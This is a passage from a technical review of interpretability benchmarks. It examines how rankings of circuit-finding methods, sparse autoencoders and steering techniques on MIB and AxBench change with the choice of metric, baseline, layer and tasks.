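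Improved edge selection is easier to judge because it covers nine cells. It beats EAP-IG-inputs on CPR in seven of them, but its mean CPR is only slightly higher, at 1.74 compared with 1.68. Its mean CMD on the same nine cells is 0.080, compared with 0.047 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.041 for EAP-IG-activations, although Arad and colleagues describe its CMD scores as especially strong. Most of the difference comes from a score of 0.45 on MCQA with Llama. Without that cell, all three methods average between 0.030 and 0.035.

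Small gains are also hard to trust because the test sets may differ. Arad and colleagues say that all their results come from the private test sets, but their figures for the older methods match MIB's scores on the public sets. On the private sets, MIB's own CPR scores for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI are 1.89 for GPT-2 and 1.73 for Qwen. The edge-selection entry does not improve on either of these scores, while the hybrid ensemble still leads on IOI.

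A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths through the model instead of edges. On IOI, their method has a CPR of 2.24 for GPT-2, well above EAP-IG-inputs, but only 0.35 for Qwen, where random circuits score 0.28. If the benchmark had used only GPT-2, as many earlier papers did, the method would have looked like one of the best in the competition. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

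### Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner on more tasks

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), the mask-learning method that reached first place on the leaderboard in 2026, would keep that rank for any choice of the benchmark's tasks, whether results are combined by mean score, mean rank or majority vote. Arora and colleagues report that it leads in every pairing of model and task, with a CPR between 45.9% and 343.0% higher than the runner-up's.

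The leaderboard's second summary column would shrink the lead but keep the order. It passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then averages the results. A rise in CPR from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to the transformed score, while a rise from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. This limits the influence of extreme overshoot but still gives it some credit.

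MAttr ranks first on CPR partly because it is trained for it. Its training objective is the logit difference, with every circuit size equally likely at each step, so on average it is close to CPR. When Arora and colleagues drew small sizes more often, CPR fell, but compactness, their score for small circuits that still get the answer right, improved enough to overtake integrated gradients. Users can therefore train MAttr for whichever score matters to them, as long as they have a good reason to prefer it.

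Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods for ranking attention heads on tasks that are mostly outside MIB. They used up to five tasks in each of three language models, including subject-verb agreement, copying a repeated sequence and tracking which object is in which box. The table gives selected results over all fifteen task-model pairings for faithfulness, kill (the damage from removing the circuit) and net (which subtracts damage to other tasks), each summarized by the circuit recognition score. "Signed" methods put the highest scores first, while "unsigned" methods ignore the sign of the score.

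| Method | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, worst case | Kill, mean | Net, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, unsigned | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
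| EAP, unsigned | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

MAttr is still more faithful than the gradient methods on these tasks, but it no longer leads overall. Its rank also depends on how the results are averaged. MAttr is more faithful than JuntaLearner in eight of the fifteen pairings and has a better worst case, but JuntaLearner has a slightly higher mean. On net, MAttr falls behind signed EAP.

The order of the older methods changes more. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on both of MIB's scores, but here EAP beats EAP-IG on all three measures when both are signed. Exact patching, which gave mixed results in MIB, is among the best here. These changes could be due to the tasks, but this comparison also ranks heads instead of edges and uses a different summary score. Running both sets of tasks with the same components and score would isolate the effect of the tasks.

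### Additions to the current leaders

Two of the three competition teams in the circuit track built on EAP-IG, MIB's best method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also builds on existing methods, replacing the ordinary gradient in EAP and EAP-IG-inputs with RelP, which uses a modified backward pass. It reports that RelP works well for scoring edges. The test covers only Llama, averages three random seeds, takes the older methods' scores from the MIB paper and reports the best-performing variant of RelP. Choosing the best of several variants tends to favour the new method, because its score may be partly due to luck that a single fixed baseline did not have.

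A benchmark encourages researchers to modify the leading method. Its code is public, a modified version keeps its strengths on the benchmark's tasks, and even a small gain can move the new version up the table. A method based on a different idea has to match the results of years of tuning before anyone notices it. Dehghani and colleagues described the same advantage for GLUE entrants who adopted that benchmark's established tricks.

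But most engineering also progresses by building on good methods, and some of the additions were not trivial. The hybrid ensemble improved CPR on IOI with GPT-2 by 0.58, far more than the change between test sets. Discarding edges whose scores change sign addresses a known defect of EAP-IG, and would be sensible even if it didn't improve leaderboard results. A gain on tasks and models that the team did not use during development would distinguish a real improvement from a lucky adjustment, but most of the 2025 entries lack scores on the larger models.

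MAttr's success is evidence that the benchmark did not limit the field to small changes. MAttr learns its scores by training, as UGS does, and it overtook the gradient methods by a wide margin within eighteen months of MIB's release. But it is related to those methods. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of training with plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of the integrated-gradients scores.

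## Choosing baselines and layers when ranking feature methods

MIB's second track ranks methods for finding a single concept inside an activation, including sparse autoencoders. How well sparse autoencoders do depends on whether methods are scored by their average across the model's layers or by their best layer. It also depends on which methods they are compared with, which can range from partly random autoencoders to methods that learn from labelled examples.

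### Swapping a hypothesised variable

In the causal-variable track, a method's score is the share of swaps that produce the answer a hypothesis predicts. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter there. The two variables are therefore the answer position and the answer token.

Suppose one question has options labeled A to D and the third is correct, so the model answers C. Another question has options labeled Q to T, and the first is correct. We then take the part of the activation that a method has identified and copy it from the second question to the first. If that part encodes the answer's position, the model should now answer A, the first option in the original question. It should answer Q if the part encodes the answer token instead.

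Mueller and colleagues use pairs of questions that differ in the answer's position, the letters, or both. If only the position differs, both variables predict the same answer, so those pairs cannot show which variable a method has found.

The track compares five methods. The simplest uses the full vector and swaps the whole activation. The others swap only part of it, using neurons (the entries of the vector), principal components, SAE latents or distributed alignment search (DAS). The SAE latents come from two public collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

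For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, training adjusts a mask that selects which parts to swap, until the swaps produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts. These three methods therefore use the hypothesis to select parts but not to create them. DAS starts with random perpendicular directions and trains them on the same goal, so Mueller and colleagues expected it to do best and treat it as an upper reference for the others.

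SAE latents have a small handicap. Let $x_b$ be the activation on the first input, $h_b$ and $h_c$ the latents' activations on the two inputs, and $m$ a mask that is 1 for selected latents and 0 for the rest. The activation after the swap is

$$x_b + W_D\,[\,m \odot (h_c - h_b)\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct keeps its value from the first input. A mask that selects every neuron copies the second activation exactly, but a mask that selects every latent does not.

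### Mean over layers or best layer

Mueller and colleagues run each method at every layer and report both the mean and the best result. The table gives the scores, with ranks in brackets, for the answer token on ARC (Easy) with Gemma-2 2B.

| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (1) | 94 (4) |
| Neurons | 82 (2) | 99 (2) |
| Principal components | 78 (3) | 98 (3) |
| SAE latents | 70 (4) | 89 (5) |
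| Full vector | 63 (5) | 100 (1) |

Six of the ten pairs change order between the two columns, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2. The full vector goes from last to first, and DAS drops from first to fourth.

The mean is probably the fairer measure here. At the last layer, the activation at the final token determines the model's answer, so swapping all of it also swaps the answer. Mueller and colleagues call this success "logically guaranteed", and it does not show that the method can separate the answer token from anything else. For this variable, DAS could use only half as many directions as the activation has entries, which may be why it scores below 100.

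At most other layers, the full vector does poorly because the answer token is mixed with information about position, and these low scores reduce its mean across layers. For the answer position, where the last layer offers no such guarantee, DAS beats the full vector by 76 to 43 on the mean and by 88 to 74 at the best layer.

The mean across layers can penalize a method for failing to find a variable in layers where it doesn't exist. The best-layer score is better for someone who wants to edit a model, since they need only one good layer, but the highest of 26 scores is partly luck unless the researcher chooses the layer on separate validation data. Reporting how far each method beats the full vector at the same layer would remove the unearned credit methods get at the end of the model.

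The ranking of SAE latents and principal components also depends on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. For the answer token on MCQA with Gemma-2, SAE latents have the higher mean (73 compared with 57), but principal components score higher at their best layer (96 compared with 90). Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components do badly on MCQA because they are computed from only about 100 examples. The SAEs had already been trained on a large amount of other text. On ARC (Easy), which has thousands of examples, principal components score higher on the answer token by both measures.

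### SAE latents compared with neurons

The next table averages scores over the 16 combinations of task, model and variable for which all five methods have percentage scores. These combinations cover ARC (Easy), MCQA, addition and RAVEL on Gemma and Llama.

| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Neurons | 64.4 | 75.9 |
| SAE latents | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Principal components | 57.3 | 73.5 |
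| Full vector | 50.1 | 69.9 |

Averaged over layers, neurons score higher than SAE latents in all 16 combinations, so no choice or weighting of these tasks can reverse the ranking. At the best layer, SAE latents lead in three of the 16, by one point each.

The comparison with principal components is much less stable, and its result depends on the task. Mueller and colleagues describe SAE latents as the worst method apart from the full vector, but when scores are averaged over layers, SAE latents beat principal components in ten combinations, lose in five and tie in one. Principal components win all four combinations on ARC, and SAE latents win all six on RAVEL.

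DAS has the highest mean in 15 of the 16, but a high score from a supervised method needs checking. When Mueller and colleagues used pairs of sums that differ only in whether they carry a one, DAS seemed to find the carry variable in Llama's middle layers. In those pairs, however, the tens digit of the result always changes with the carry. DAS failed when they used random pairs, so it had probably found the tens digit rather than the carry.

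SAEBench's best autoencoder may therefore still do worse than neurons, which that benchmark does not rank. But MIB tested only existing public autoencoders, and those for Gemma use the JumpReLU design. A better design might match neurons on RAVEL, where the gap in mean score is 1 to 4 points. It would have to close a larger gap, of 6 to 14 points, on the multiple-choice tasks.

### Partly random autoencoders as a baseline

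Researchers can also compare an autoencoder with a version whose encoder or decoder is kept at or near its random starting values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three such versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The frozen-decoder version keeps random latent directions throughout training, so only the encoder can learn when each latent should be active. The frozen-encoder version keeps random weights for detecting features and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen-decoder version can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

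The table shows results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

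The soft-frozen version scores 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scores 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current metrics are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

Saying that the random baselines match the trained autoencoder is too strong for some of these results. No single baseline comes close on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder does well on RAVEL and the frozen decoder on probing, so picking the best baseline for each metric makes the random baselines look better as a group. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 comparisons per metric across two language models and three layers, and the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons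 are weak evidence that the versions are equal.

Training can also move every latent in the soft-frozen decoder a long way toward something useful, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of matching any given concept exactly. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept perpendicular to that point. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with such a concept, the RAVEL score fell to 0.681. That is below the trained score but still surprisingly high.

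The probing score of the version with a frozen decoder is easier to explain. Its encoder was trained normally, and probing does not use the decoder, as Chanin's test with shuffled directions showed.

An intervention that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it leaves the other facts alone but never changes the intended one. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scores 0.512 and its random versions score between 0.491 and 0.509. These scores are similar mainly because none of the autoencoders works. Of the three RAVEL comparisons, only the one on layer 12 is informative.

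Even so, if a baseline autoencoder with severely restricted directions can match a trained one on RAVEL, a lead of 0.02 is poor evidence of better features. Matryoshka leads BatchTopK by that much in Ghosh and colleagues' larger dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. They then ran the same designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. TopK came first and Matryoshka last, although Matryoshka had ranked first in the original *SynthSAEBench* results. They measured recovery differently and reused the settings from their own experiment, so training choices may explain part of the reversal.

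### The AxBench dispute over steering

The best-known comparison between sparse autoencoders and simple baselines concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its text expresses a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested about a dozen methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. To steer with a latent, they add a multiple of its direction to the activation. A language model then judges the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept ($c$), follows the user's instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

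$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. AxBench also has a detection test, which measures how well a method distinguishes texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The table gives selected averages over the four layers.

| Method | Needs labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
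| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, matched by description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component | Yes | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detecting and steering.

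Even within this table, how SAE latents compare on steering depends on the baseline. Difference in means beats them, but a linear probe and a principal component do not. The probe is one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering, so a method that does well at one may do poorly at the other. Similarly, using labels to choose latents raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering.

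Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of the latents. They acknowledge that these descriptions often focus on particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the autoencoders' poor results. Two later papers argue that steering works much better when the latents are chosen more carefully.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to the input from latents that change the output. They strengthen a latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure whether the words its direction favours become more likely. Excluding latents that have little effect on the output raises the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench.

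Only part of that gain comes from selecting latents. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test without removing any latents, they scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, higher than the original results. This difference accounts for about 29% of the gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain it. The filter also drops concepts from the autoencoders' average, while the other methods' scores come from AxBench and cover every concept. A fair test would rescore the other methods on the remaining concepts.

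Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the descriptions. They matched latents to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. On several of the 11 forums they used, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. The table lists the main differences between the two evaluations on Gemma-2-9B.

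| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic descriptions per layer | Up to 50 best matches between latents and tags per forum |
| Filter for effect on output | None | A low threshold on Arad and colleagues' score |
| Autoencoders | Less sparse, with existing descriptions | 131,000 latents, L0 of about 10 |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent's activation at a set value |
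| Instructions for each concept | 10 | 20 |
| LoRA score | Measured on AxBench's concepts | Copied from AxBench |

Jørgensen and Hansen say another difference is that they chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this is unlikely to explain the gap.

With 100 random latents and the original descriptions, they got scores broadly similar to AxBench's, unlike Arad and colleagues. Latents chosen by the new procedure steered better even with their old descriptions, so the choice of latent matters as well as its label. High sparsity made little difference, and filtering for effect on output helped only modestly. The method also worked on layer 17 and on forums they had not used for tuning, but they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with it.

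Simpler concepts also helped the competing methods. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's descriptions, and LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun it. Their result shows that some latents steer well. AxBench was a harder test because it measured how well a latent steers when someone else has picked the concept from a long list.

Other work also suggests that steering results depend on how latents are selected. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose latents by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token, which raised AxBench-style scores on all three models tested. BatchTopK autoencoders had the most consistent gains,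 so the selection rule could also change which architecture ranks first.

Baselines can improve as well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA steering score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, using AxBench's judge model and prompts. AxBench reported about 0.64 for LoRA on that model and at most 0.731 for prompting. The training setups may differ, but a gain of 0.27 shows that a baseline's published score can become outdated. A paper that improves its own method but copies old scores for competing methods will tend to overstate its progress.

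### Searching for unknown concepts

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can object that these tests leave out the task autoencoders are meant for. Wu and colleagues note that supervised methods require researchers to know the concepts in advance. DAS needs a hypothesis about the variable, and difference in means needs examples with and without the concept. An autoencoder needs neither, so it might reveal something in a model that nobody thought to look for. MIB supplies every method with the hypothesis at the start and gives no credit for proposing a new one.

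AxBench depends to some extent on concepts discovered with autoencoders. Its 500 concepts per layer came from descriptions of autoencoder latents, and the supervised methods then learned directions for those concepts. But a person or a language model could have listed many of the same concepts without an autoencoder.

The defence explains autoencoders' loss to DAS better than their loss to neurons, which need no labels either. In MIB, neurons and SAE latents used the same kind of mask, trained on the same hypothesis. But Mueller and colleagues did not penalise large masks during training, and the score does not depend on how many parts a mask selects. A mask of 800 neurons could therefore get the same score as a mask of three latents, although a researcher could read descriptions of the three latents and would learn little from 800 neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Limiting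 every method to, say, 20 parts would test whether autoencoders have this advantage.

Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen autoencoders had nearly the same interpretability scores as trained ones. If a metric can barely distinguish the two, a plausible description of a latent is weak evidence that the latent matches something the model uses.

A more direct test would be to hide a concept or behaviour in a model and give teams different tools to find it, without telling them what to look for. The tools could include trained autoencoders, partly random ones, principal components and ordinary prompting. Researchers would score each team on how often it found the concept or behaviour and how many false leads it followed.

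Finding concepts and steering a model with them may also call for different tools. Wu and colleagues regard autoencoders and supervised directions as complementary. Their synthetic training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for each concept cost under one cent. A researcher could therefore use an autoencoder to suggest concepts and then train a supervised direction for each one worth steering. For that purpose, whether the autoencoder finds the important concepts matters more than how well its latents steer.
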